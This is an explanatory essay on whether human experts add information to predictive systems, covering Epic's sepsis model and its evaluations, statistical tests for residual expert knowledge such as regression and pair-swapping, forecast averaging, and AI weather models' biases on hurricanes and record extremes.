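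Borrowed suspicion explains only part of the drop, because the record also contains less information of every kind early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple formula that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. With the earlier cutoff, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. If the simple formula is a fair comparison, more than half of the drop in Epic's model would have happened without borrowing.

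The method may also make the model look slightly worse than it is. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. Some patients without sepsis may therefore have had higher maximum scores just because their longer stays gave them more chances to reach a high score. That could explain an AUC below 0.5, but not the lack of any useful early signal.

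These results show that staff were usually earlier than the model, but not that they were more accurate. Doctors order blood cultures and lactate tests for many patients who turn out not to have sepsis, and Kamran and colleagues didn't count those tests as false alarms.

Other studies found similar delays. In *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, clinicians had ordered antimicrobial drugs or a blood culture a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the model's score reached its more accurate thresholds. At those thresholds, the model could have identified only 13% to 20% of patients usefully early.

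Developers may be training models on a definition of sepsis that identifies patients too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a common research definition. Even a model that perfectly predicted Sepsis-3 onset would need to do so many hours ahead to be useful to these clinicians.

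### Physicians' judgment in the first 15 minutes

To compare accuracy directly, researchers need to record what doctors think before the tests come back. Knack and colleagues (2024) did this in *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* ("gestalt" here means a doctor's overall impression). In the emergency department of an urban teaching hospital, 59 senior physicians rated the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100 in 2,484 encounters with critically ill patients whose diagnosis wasn't obvious. They gave one rating 15 minutes after the patient arrived and another at 60 minutes. Of these patients, 275 (11%) left the hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis.

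Knack and colleagues compared the physicians with four standard scores that staff can calculate from measurements such as pulse and blood pressure, and with their own machine-learning model, which selected its inputs from the clinical data. They did not test Epic's model.

| Method, using what was available at 15 minutes | AUC |
|---|---|
| Physician's impression | 0.90 |
| Machine-learning formula | 0.84 |
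| Standard scores (SIRS, SOFA, qSOFA and MEWS) | 0.66 to 0.67 |

The results at 60 minutes were much the same. The physicians could see and talk to the patient, while the formula received only recorded data, so the study doesn't show that they would beat the formula using the same information. The reference standard may also have favored the physicians, because one who suspects sepsis at 15 minutes will order tests, write notes and start treatment that partly determine the final diagnosis. But that alone doesn't easily explain their large lead over the four standard scores.

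### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single formula, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUC before the onset of sepsis ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

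The first version had failed a test that counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. When the researchers repeated this test on the second version, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the sepsis cases it caught, the second version typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order. The original's worst flaw therefore seems to be largely gone.

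Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024, so its scores couldn't influence decisions. They concluded that it did not perform significantly worse when they counted only scores from before treatment. Its AUC for Sepsis-3 stayed at about 0.89 with only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 with only scores from before the first lactate order. A measure of precision rose with the lactate cutoff, which suggests that this cutoff also changed the mix of patients, so the drop is hard to interpret.

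Even the better results overstate how useful the second version could be to a doctor. More than two thirds of the visits at Mass General Brigham were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and a model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle as less likely to have sepsis than one with pneumonia. The AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department and 0.74 among those triage nurses had put in the most urgent category. The physicians in the study by Knack and colleagues reached 0.90 with critically ill patients, though the two groups of patients came from different hospitals and the researchers defined sepsis differently.

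The second version also needs staff to order a blood count. Without one, its scores in the first hour are too unreliable to use, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. By contrast, the physicians in Knack's study gave their ratings after 15 minutes.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show that the model's measured accuracy depends on how it is scored. They tested the second version, without retraining, on 31,951 visits to three hospitals near Boston. Under the usual method, which uses only the highest score from each visit, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and raised 6 false alerts for every true one. They then went through each visit hour by hour, as a nurse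 would experience it, and checked whether sepsis followed a recent high score within the next eight hours. By this method, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting the alert for eight hours after it went off, as hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUC fell to 0.53.

Dutta and colleagues, who also tested predictions for the next eight hours, got a better result of 0.84. Their version was trained on local patients, which may explain some of the difference. The two teams also averaged their results differently.

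Sepsis-3 also complicates every test of the model, because an infection counts as suspected only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis nobody notices or treats, the alert will count as a false alarm. Live alerts can also bias the results in the model's favor, since an alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which can help make the prediction correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

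By August 2025, four years after the Michigan validation, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organizations still used the first. Hospitals often introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients, so wide use is poor evidence that a model is accurate. A high AUC is better evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model captures what doctors know. The first version did reach an AUC of 0.87, but mostly because of scores recorded after doctors had noticed the problem themselves.

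### Systems that seem to help patients

Other sepsis systems have better results. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, scans hospital records for signs of sepsis and prompts clinicians to confirm or dismiss its alerts. Adams and colleagues studied its use at five hospitals, in more than 590,000 patient encounters, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality adjusted for patient differences was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, gives the relative reduction as 18.7% and notes that the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly.

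Clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest for the patients with the clearest signs, who might also have been the easiest to treat. The adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the patients' records. TREWS had flagged the patients in both groups, so the comparison measures the value of responding quickly to an alert, not of having the system.

Wong and colleagues say that COMPOSER, a deep learning system, has generally had higher reported accuracy than Epic's second version. The evidence that COMPOSER helps patients comes from a before-and-after study, which compares patients treated before a hospital adopted the system with those treated afterward. Such a study can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes over the same period, such as staff training or a milder flu season.

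An alert can even change which patients are counted as having sepsis. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis in the year before it introduces an alert, and 20 of them die. The next year, the alert prompts doctors to test more people. They diagnose 100 similar patients, of whom 20 die, and 50 milder cases, of whom 2 die. Mortality among sepsis patients falls from 20% to about 15%, although the alert hasn't prevented any deaths. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about a study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's first version. That study also used billing codes to identify sepsis.

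Randomized trials avoid these problems, but they are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only 3 of its 11 studies measured effects on patients' care or outcomes. One was a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, which should save some lives, but it doesn't prove that the alert lowers mortality.

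An alert could help even if doctors are better at recognizing sepsis, because software checks every patient several times an hour, while doctors assess a patient only when they are thinking about that patient. The physicians in Knack's study were at the bedside of someone critically ill. On an ordinary ward at night, a less accurate warning may be the only one. But the software also does worse on wards. At Mass General Brigham, the second version's AUC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.82 on the wards.

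## Why a failed override does not show that the expert knows nothing useful

Doctors had an advantage over the first version of Epic's sepsis model, but in several other fields experts' changes to an accurate system added little or did harm. Such results can seem to show that the system is efficient relative to the experts. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The experts' overrides do not improve the system's average accuracy.
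2. If the experts could predict the direction of the system's errors, their overrides would improve its average accuracy.
3. The overrides tested used everything the experts know and aimed only at accuracy.
4. The cases tested represent the whole domain.
5. Therefore the system is efficient relative to the experts.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 for the tested cases. Premise 3 rules out that the experts held back useful knowledge, and premise 4 extends the conclusion to the rest of the domain. Premise 2 is the weakest, because an expert can know something about the system's errors and still make its predictions worse by acting on it.

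### Do the overrides really add nothing?

The main objection to premise 1 is that a study can fail to detect a real improvement. An expert's knowledge may reduce the system's error by only a few percent, and a study of a hundred cases would usually miss a gain that small.

Some studies are too large for this objection to matter. Planners at the European retailer changed about 1.5 million forecasts without improving accuracy on average. With that many changes, chance could not have hidden much of a gain. So Premise 1 holds for that retailer, but researchers have to check it separately for each system and group of experts.

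### How useful knowledge can make a forecast worse

Suppose a system forecasts tomorrow's temperature with a mean squared error of 10. Most of the error, u, has a variance of 9 and comes from weather that nobody could have foreseen. The rest, c, has a variance of 1 and comes from local conditions that the system handles badly. A local forecaster has an imprecise impression of c, given by s = c + n, where n is noise with a variance of 2. The terms u, c and n each average zero and are unrelated to one another.

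If the forecaster adds the whole impression to the system's forecast, the remaining error is

(u + c) − (c + n) = u − n

The override removes c, which has a variance of 1, but adds noise with a variance of 2. The mean squared error rises from 10 to 9 + 2 = 11.

Now suppose the forecaster adds only a fraction k of the impression. The remaining error is u + (1 − k)c − kn, and its mean square is

9 + (1 − k)² + 2k² = 10 − 2k + 3k²

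This is smallest when k is 1/3, where it equals 10 − 2/3 + 1/3, or about 9.67.

| Share of the impression added to the forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One third | 9.67 |
| Half | 9.75 |
| Two thirds | 10 |
| All | 11 |

The best share of the impression to apply is one third, because the real local effect accounts for 1 of the 3 units of variance in the impression. A forecaster who feels that the forecast is 3 degrees too low should raise it by only 1 degree. If all the parts follow a bell curve, the impression points in the right direction about 56% of the time. The system is therefore not efficient relative to this forecaster, even though the forecaster's full overrides raise error by 10%.

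Experts who see their results may learn to make smaller changes where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting, but planners and judges often get poor feedback or none. Premise 2 can't be defended by saying that experts who never learn this can't predict the errors, because they may have useful information and fail to use it well. Even if the forecaster never learns, a formula can make use of the forecaster's information by dividing every change by three.

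*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of AI advice on the people who receive it into the value of its new information, if used perfectly, and a penalty for using it imperfectly. The same split works for an expert's override. In the temperature example, the forecaster's information is worth 0.33 and the penalty for moving too far is 1.33, so the override increases the error by 1. A study that measures only this added value of −1 can't distinguish the forecaster from one who has no information and adds pure noise with a variance of 1.

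Double counting, which Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists, is another source of the penalty. In the model by Amin and colleagues, if the AI keeps improving and people keep double counting, the AI alone eventually outperforms people who use it.

### Other goals and missing information

Premise 3 often fails because experts have goals besides accuracy. Hurricane forecasters, for example, deliberately avoid large swings between forecasts. Many experiments also withhold the private information that experts would normally have.

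Researchers can avoid part of the problem by studying experts at work, where they have their usual information. The bail judges had that information, and most still did worse than the algorithm. But the bail study had to infer the judges' views of risk from whom they released. The chest X-ray experiment asked for a probability separately from the decision, which makes it easier to tell whether an expert made a poor estimate or had a different goal.

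### Rare cases

Premise 4 is doubtful because an expert's knowledge may matter only in unusual cases. Suppose a system misses by 20 degrees in one case out of 1,000, and an expert can always recognize and correct that error. The correction would reduce the mean squared error by 20²/1,000, or 0.4, which is more than the temperature forecaster could gain at best. But a test of 500 randomly chosen cases has a 61% chance of including none of these errors.

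One could limit the conclusion to ordinary cases. That is sensible for a company deciding whether planners should review routine forecasts, but it doesn't show that experts know nothing useful anywhere in the domain. Tests on ordinary Go games, for example, would have missed KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones.

### Regressing outcomes on both predictions

Researchers can look for residual information directly, without relying on the expert to use it well. The simplest method is to collect past cases with the system's forecast f, the expert's forecast g and the outcome Y, and estimate the regression

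Y = α + βf + γg + e

If the system is efficient relative to the expert, then apart from chance, β should be 1 and α and γ should be zero. If γ is not zero, the expert's forecast contains information about the outcome that the system's forecast lacks. This can happen even if the expert's forecast is much less accurate than the system's.

In the temperature example, the forecaster's final forecast g is the system's forecast f plus the forecaster's impression s. If the impression is unrelated to the system's forecast, the regression would give a weight of 2/3 to the system and 1/3 to the forecaster, which is the same as adding a third of the impression to the system's forecast. The possible gain is the square of the covariance between s and the system's error, divided by the variance of s, which here is 1²/3, or 0.33. Researchers would need about 230 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting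 this gain at the usual 5% threshold.

Companies can run this regression only if they keep both forecasts, and many overwrite the system's number with the planner's. The weights also have to work on new cases, since a regression always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well as the system's forecast alone. A nonzero γ could mean that the expert has private information or that the system used its own data badly.

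### Swapping doctors' decisions between identical patients

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. Their starting assumption, which the test tries to reject, is that among cases with the same recorded data, the expert's prediction is unrelated to the outcome. The test has four steps:

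1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are identical, or nearly so.
2. For each pair, toss a coin and, if it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Score the expert's predictions against the outcomes in the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Calculate the share of the shuffled versions that score better than the real data, counting ties as half on average.

If the expert used only the recorded data, shuffling their predictions among cases with identical records should leave accuracy about the same. If almost none of the shuffled versions score as well as the original, the expert could tell apart cases that look identical in the records.

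The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to hospitalize each patient. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates the risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome, which the researchers defined as needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and having to return to the hospital within 30 days.

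| Who goes to the hospital | Share hospitalized | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctor chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors hospitalized many patients who turned out not to need it, so most of the rules look more accurate than the doctors. But a rule that sends home everyone with a score of 7 or less would miss more than a quarter of the adverse outcomes. The rule that matched the doctors' sensitivity did slightly worse, though the gap could be due to chance. Judged only by this table, the doctors seem to add little or nothing.

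For the test, Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts. Swapping the decisions in a pair changes the number of mistakes only if the doctors hospitalized one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. There were 44 such pairs, and in 42 of them the doctors had hospitalized the right patient. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions of the decisions would be likely to do as well (p < 0.001). With only 100 pairs, the doctors were right in 5 of the 6 pairs that counted, which was not enough for a significant result.

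So the doctors knew something that the nine facts don't contain. For example, a doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include this. A formula based on these nine facts therefore fails the all-information version of efficiency. The test doesn't show whether doctors could do better than such a formula if they had only the nine facts.

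The test is also of little use for images, since no two X-rays are identical. Failing to reject the assumption that the expert has no extra information is weak evidence for it, especially when few pairs of cases are very similar.

### From detecting information to using it

A hospital can know that its doctors have extra information without knowing which patients' cases they should decide. A follow-up paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine facts into 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Testing each group separately at the 5% threshold would produce about 33 significant results even if the doctors knew nothing extra.

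They therefore used a program to sort patients into seven larger groups. Within each group, a decision tree that asks up to three yes-or-no questions should not be able to predict much more about who will have an adverse outcome. In 724 patients whose data the program had not used, doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups. Adding the decisions to the program's predictions cut the mean squared error by about 6%, from 0.144 to 0.136, but this was not statistically significant. A yes-or-no decision made mainly to avoid missing a dangerous case conveys only part of what the doctor knows.

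In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, on 500 chest X-rays. The reference standard was the majority vote of a panel of five other radiologists. Overall, the radiologists and algorithms were about equally accurate. But on the 148 X-rays where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, each radiologist's answers were more closely related to the panel's verdicts than any algorithm's were.

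This does not mean that the radiologists should have had the last word on those X-rays. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The next table shows what would have happened if each radiologist had overridden the algorithms whenever they disagreed.

| Radiologist | Errors corrected | New errors | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 17 | +1 |
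| Second | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| Third | 8 | 7 | +1 |

All three radiologists had useful information, even though their overrides would have added almost nothing to accuracy or reduced it. Only 28% of the 148 patients were free of the condition, compared with 51% of those the first radiologist cleared. That is a large change in probability, but barely enough to justify reversing a yes-or-no answer. Giving the patients this radiologist cleared a 49% probability of the condition and the others 79%, instead of 72% for everyone, would lower the Brier score from 0.203 to 0.187. The gain would probably be smaller on new patients, because the same patients were used to calculate these percentages and to measure the gain.

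A hospital could identify this group in advance from the algorithms' answers alone. However, those yes-or-no answers may hide differences in the algorithms' underlying scores, and a panel of radiologists may share habits with the radiologists being tested.

People can also add information even when they are clearly the weaker predictors. In the same paper, Alur and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which people guessed from photos which groups had solved an escape room, a puzzle game. A program that used 33 facts about each photo was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of guessers. But people's guesses helped predict success among the photos that a large family of simple decision trees could not tell apart.

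### Newer tests

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measured how much information the expert and the system each add, and how much of it people use. They trained one program to predict the outcome from the system's predictions alone, and another to predict it from those predictions and the expert's judgment. The amount by which the second program outperforms the first estimates the value of the information that the expert's judgment adds to the system's predictions.

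One study tested this on chest X-rays, using five image models and radiologists' written reports. The outcome was measured by two blood tests that can reveal heart problems, so the reference standard didn't depend on another radiologist's opinion. For all five models, the reports and the model each added information to the other. Radiologists in ordinary practice often see the patient's history, so some of their advantage may have come from that.

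Their analysis of deepfakes, or faked videos, shows the opposite problem. For the task of judging which videos were genuine, an AI's predictions provided about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgments provided about 15%. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their judgments provided only about 30%, less than half the value of the predictions alone.

All these methods become harder to interpret when the expert's action can change the outcome. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the swapping test to a Georgia State University program in which software flagged at-risk students and advisors decided how to help. They swapped actions, such as recommending a new schedule, between students with similar records. Five of the 20 kinds of action were significantly related to later grades or enrollment. If none of the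 20 had a real effect, about two would still pass a 5% test for each outcome by chance, because the researchers looked for both good and bad results.

If students who received an action from their advisors enrolled more often, the advisors might have chosen the right students, but the action might also have helped anyone. Students who ask for help with their schedule may be more likely to enroll anyway. An action that goes mostly to students in trouble can look harmful when it helps. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of actions and outcomes alone can't distinguish these explanations, so they also read the advisors' notes. The notes mentioned money problems, career plans and family circumstances that the software's data lacked, which makes it more likely that the advisors used private information.

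The same problem could affect the bleeding study, because a hospitalized patient is more likely to get an urgent procedure than one at home. The hospitals reduced this risk by having a different specialist decide on the procedure, and the researchers also counted patients who went home and later returned.

### Averaging the system and the expert

A company that finds residual information can use it without giving the expert the final say. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Blattberg and Hoch studied five business forecasting situations and found that combining a model's forecast with a manager's always beat using either one alone. On average, the combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. They also assessed a rule that weights each forecast 50%.

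The temperature example shows why equal weights can work. Averaging the system's forecast with the forecaster's is the same as adding half of the impression to the system's forecast. The average has an error of 9.75, which is lower than the system's 10 and the forecaster's 11, and close to the best possible 9.67. Equal weights also avoid the need to estimate exact weights, which would be hard with few past cases.

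But equal weights become a worse choice as the system improves. If a new version of the system corrects most of the local effect, so that the variance of c falls from 1 to 0.25 while the forecaster's noise stays the same, the system's error is 9.25. Averaging would raise it to about 9.56, and the best weight on the forecaster's impression falls from a third to a ninth. Equal weighting may therefore do harm with the models of 2026 even if it worked with those of 1990, so a company should estimate the weights again after each major upgrade.

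Combining forecasts also helps less when their errors are correlated. If two forecasts have the same mean squared error v and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has a mean squared error of v(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the error when the correlation is zero but reduces it by less than 1% when the correlation is 0.985. Byun and Wilder measured a correlation of 0.985 between people and a language model on ForecastBench questions, even after prompting the model to reason differently from people.

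Overrides can help on average and still be too large. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared economic forecasts before and after forecasters adjusted the output of their own models. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with some significant exceptions, but they tended to be too large. Similarly, in the temperature example, anyone who adds between one third and two thirds of the impression improves the forecast, but would improve it more by adding less.

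### Good overriders hidden in an average

Overrides can have no effect on average even when some experts override well. Suppose 10 planners each cut the average error by 9 loaves, and another 90 each raise it by 1. If they all change the same number of forecasts, the average effect is zero, but the company would gain by letting only the 10 continue. The bail judges who beat the algorithm were a minority like this. One expert's overrides can also cancel out if they improve accuracy on one kind of case and reduce it on another.

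However, anyone who searches for good overriders will find planners who look skilled, even if none are. Suppose 100 planners know nothing useful and each changes 50 forecasts, with an even chance of improving each one. About 10 of them will improve at least 30 of the 50 by luck. If a manager promotes those 10, they will each improve only about 25 out of 50 the next year.

A company can tell whether its planners' skill is real only from results it didn't use to choose them, as with Fama's successful investors. If it has just one year of records, it can choose planners using half of the records and score them on the other half.

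The data used to test a policy has to stay out of every choice made in designing it. In the follow-up study of bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues considered policies that could hospitalize everyone in a group, send everyone home or leave the decision to the doctor, which gives 3⁷, or 2,187, policies for seven groups. One of them left only one group to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It cut the false-positive rate from 77.0% to 53.6%, but sensitivity fell from 99.7% to 97.4%, below the 99% that guidelines require. The researchers present this policy only as an illustration. They chose the best trade-offs using the same 724 patients on whom they measured them, so it might do worse on new patients.

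### When a successful override counts against the system

A single successful override is weak evidence that a system is inefficient. A small override in a random direction will improve the prediction fairly often, and people remember the ones that worked. To count as evidence, the success must be repeatable. The expert should describe the kind of case in advance, say which way the system will be wrong, and then be right more often than chance on new cases. If each prediction had an even chance of being correct, an expert would get five in a row right by luck about 3% of the time, and with many experts trying, it is more likely that at least one would.

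A manager who lowers a bread forecast because the street will be closed, which the system was never told, shows only that the system fails the all-information version of efficiency. To show that it also fails the same-information version, the manager would have to succeed using only the system's data, as Pelrine did against KataGo.

A hospital could also find out which missing facts explain the doctors' advantage with bleeding patients. It could record whether each patient takes blood thinners, add that to the formula and repeat the swapping test on patients who match on all ten facts. If the doctors could no longer tell such patients apart, blood thinners would probably account for most of their advantage. Otherwise, the hospital would have to look for something else that doctors notice and the records leave out.

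## Errors that people can still predict in strong systems

The Go program KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones in a consistent direction, and people could predict this error and exploit it in new games. Researchers have found similar errors in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, where experts now seldom improve a typical prediction.

### Hurricane winds in a European AI model

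In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF reported that AI models' errors were typically 5% to 15% smaller in medium-range forecasts, and that the models located tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes, much more accurately. But the models made the storms too weak. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) shows that in the 2025 season AIFS predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official US forecast, but predicted wind speed no better than a simple statistical baseline.

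AIFS underestimates storms' strongest winds partly because it divides the globe into squares up to 28 km wide, which are too coarse to show a storm's compact core. Another reason is that it is trained to minimize average squared error. Suppose a storm's 100-knot winds are equally likely to be in any of four neighboring squares, and the other three will have winds of 40 knots. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 55 knots in all four, so the strongest forecast wind is 45 knots too low.

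In August 2026, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues announced a correction to AIFS's forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity on ECMWF's website, in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. A second program uses AIFS's forecast for the area around a storm to predict how many knots to add to the wind speed. It averages the predictions of decision trees, which use 112 quantities calculated from the forecast, and neural networks, which use maps of wind, temperature and humidity. The researchers trained the program on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on 70 storms from 2025.

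The table gives mean absolute error in knots, averaged over forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead. The average signed error is in brackets, and a minus sign means the forecasts were too low.

| Storms in 2025 | AIFS | AIFS with correction | Google DeepMind | Official US forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 28.9 (−28.8) | 10.8 (−1.9) | 10.2 (−4.2) | |
| Atlantic and eastern Pacific | 35.3 (−35.3) | 11.0 (−3.2) | 10.7 (−4.5) | 10.7 (+0.6) |
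| Rapid intensification in those two oceans | 71.1 (−71.1) | 20.9 (−19.5) | 23.8 (−23.0) | 20.1 (−19.7) |
| Southern Hemisphere | 25.0 (−24.9) | 10.7 (−9.7) | 11.4 (−11.0) | |

The correction cut the error almost threefold, to about the same level as the best AI and human forecasts. Before correction, the errors were almost entirely underestimates. Their average size was 28.9, and it fell only to 28.8 when overestimates were allowed to cancel underestimates. Anyone who knew only that a wind forecast came from AIFS could therefore have predicted that it was too low.

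Knowing the direction of the errors was not enough to fix the forecasts, however. Adding 28.8 knots to every forecast would have left those for the North Atlantic about 11 knots too low on average, and those for the North Indian Ocean about 18 knots too high. The program does better because it adjusts the correction to each storm.

Even the corrected forecasts were nearly always too low in the Southern Hemisphere. One season in one region may include too few storms to show that this will continue, but a forecaster there would have good reason to check.

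Maier-Gerber and colleagues had not yet put the correction into real-time use or tested it with specialist forecasters. They designed it for AIFS's single forecast, not for its ensembles, which professional forecasters use more. In September, Local 10 advised readers to expect the ensembles to underestimate the strength of hurricanes for the rest of the 2026 season.

### Hindsight and hard cases

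When storms intensified rapidly, all the forecasts in the table were too low by at least 19 knots, including those by human forecasters. Forecasters couldn't have corrected this by adding 20 knots, because the row contains only storms that did intensify rapidly, and they didn't know beforehand which storms would.

Suppose that, of the storms that look alike today, 20% will strengthen by 40 knots and 80% by 5 knots. The average is 12 knots, so a forecaster who predicts 12 for all of them will have no bias on average. The forecasts will still be 28 knots too low for the storms that strengthen most and 7 knots too high for the rest. A study of only the storms that strengthened most would find a large bias, but forecasters could not have corrected for it because they couldn't tell in advance which storms those would be.

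In the formal condition for efficiency, E[Y − f | I] = 0, I does not include the fact that a storm went on to intensify rapidly, because nobody knew that when the forecast came out. A forecaster may know that the storm is over warm water and that its future is unusually uncertain, so the expected squared error, E[(Y − f)² | I], is large. This helps the forecaster decide how wide a range of wind speeds to warn about, but not whether to raise or lower the forecast.

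The uncorrected AIFS forecasts were 35 knots too low on average across all the storms in the same two oceans, including those that never intensified rapidly.

### Record heat, cold and wind

A dispute about AI models and extreme weather centers on the same distinction. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, preprint 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested AI models outside the range of their training data. They divided the world's land into small squares and found each square's highest temperature for each calendar month over the years 1979 to 2017. They then collected the 162,751 cases in 2020 that broke one of these heat records, along with 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records identified the same way.

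One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model. Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than the physics-based model at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better at nearly all of them. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

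Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the AI models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns. Physics-based models use equations that still apply in unprecedented conditions, but the AI forecasts behave as if softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

Hindsight could produce much of the same pattern, according to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026). Training that rewards a small average error pulls a single forecast towards the middle of the possible outcomes. GraphCast, for example, learned to minimize squared error, so each of its forecasts estimates the average of the possible outcomes. That average falls short whenever the actual outcome is extreme, as the 12-knot forecast did in the storm example. A single physics-based run shows one possible outcome instead of an average,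 so it can reach extreme values more often, which helps it when researchers score only the extremes.

To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues also tested cases in which both the physics-based model and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. The physics-based model was again more accurate, although there were far fewer cases. This result is harder to dismiss because a forecaster could have identified these cases in advance. If GraphCast's forecasts had been the best possible averages given everything the forecaster could see, including the other model's forecast, no other forecast would have had a lower expected squared error in these cases. A forecaster who had both forecasts could therefore probably have improved on GraphCast's, but the comparison doesn't show whether GraphCast's forecasts tended to be too high or too low.

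Wessel and colleagues tested two newer AI models that produce ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They scored every forecast, not just those for days when a record fell, and divided how often record heat occurred by how often the forecasts implied it would. A ratio of 1 means the probabilities were right on average, and a higher ratio means they were too low.

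| Forecast | Record heat: observed frequency divided by forecast frequency, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, 12 hours to five days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based ensemble after statistical correction | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Here the physics-based system underestimated the chance of record heat, which occurred 48% more often than its probabilities implied. A forecaster who knew this could have improved the probabilities by raising them. The statistical correction, which used forecasts from 2018 and 2019, raised them too much.

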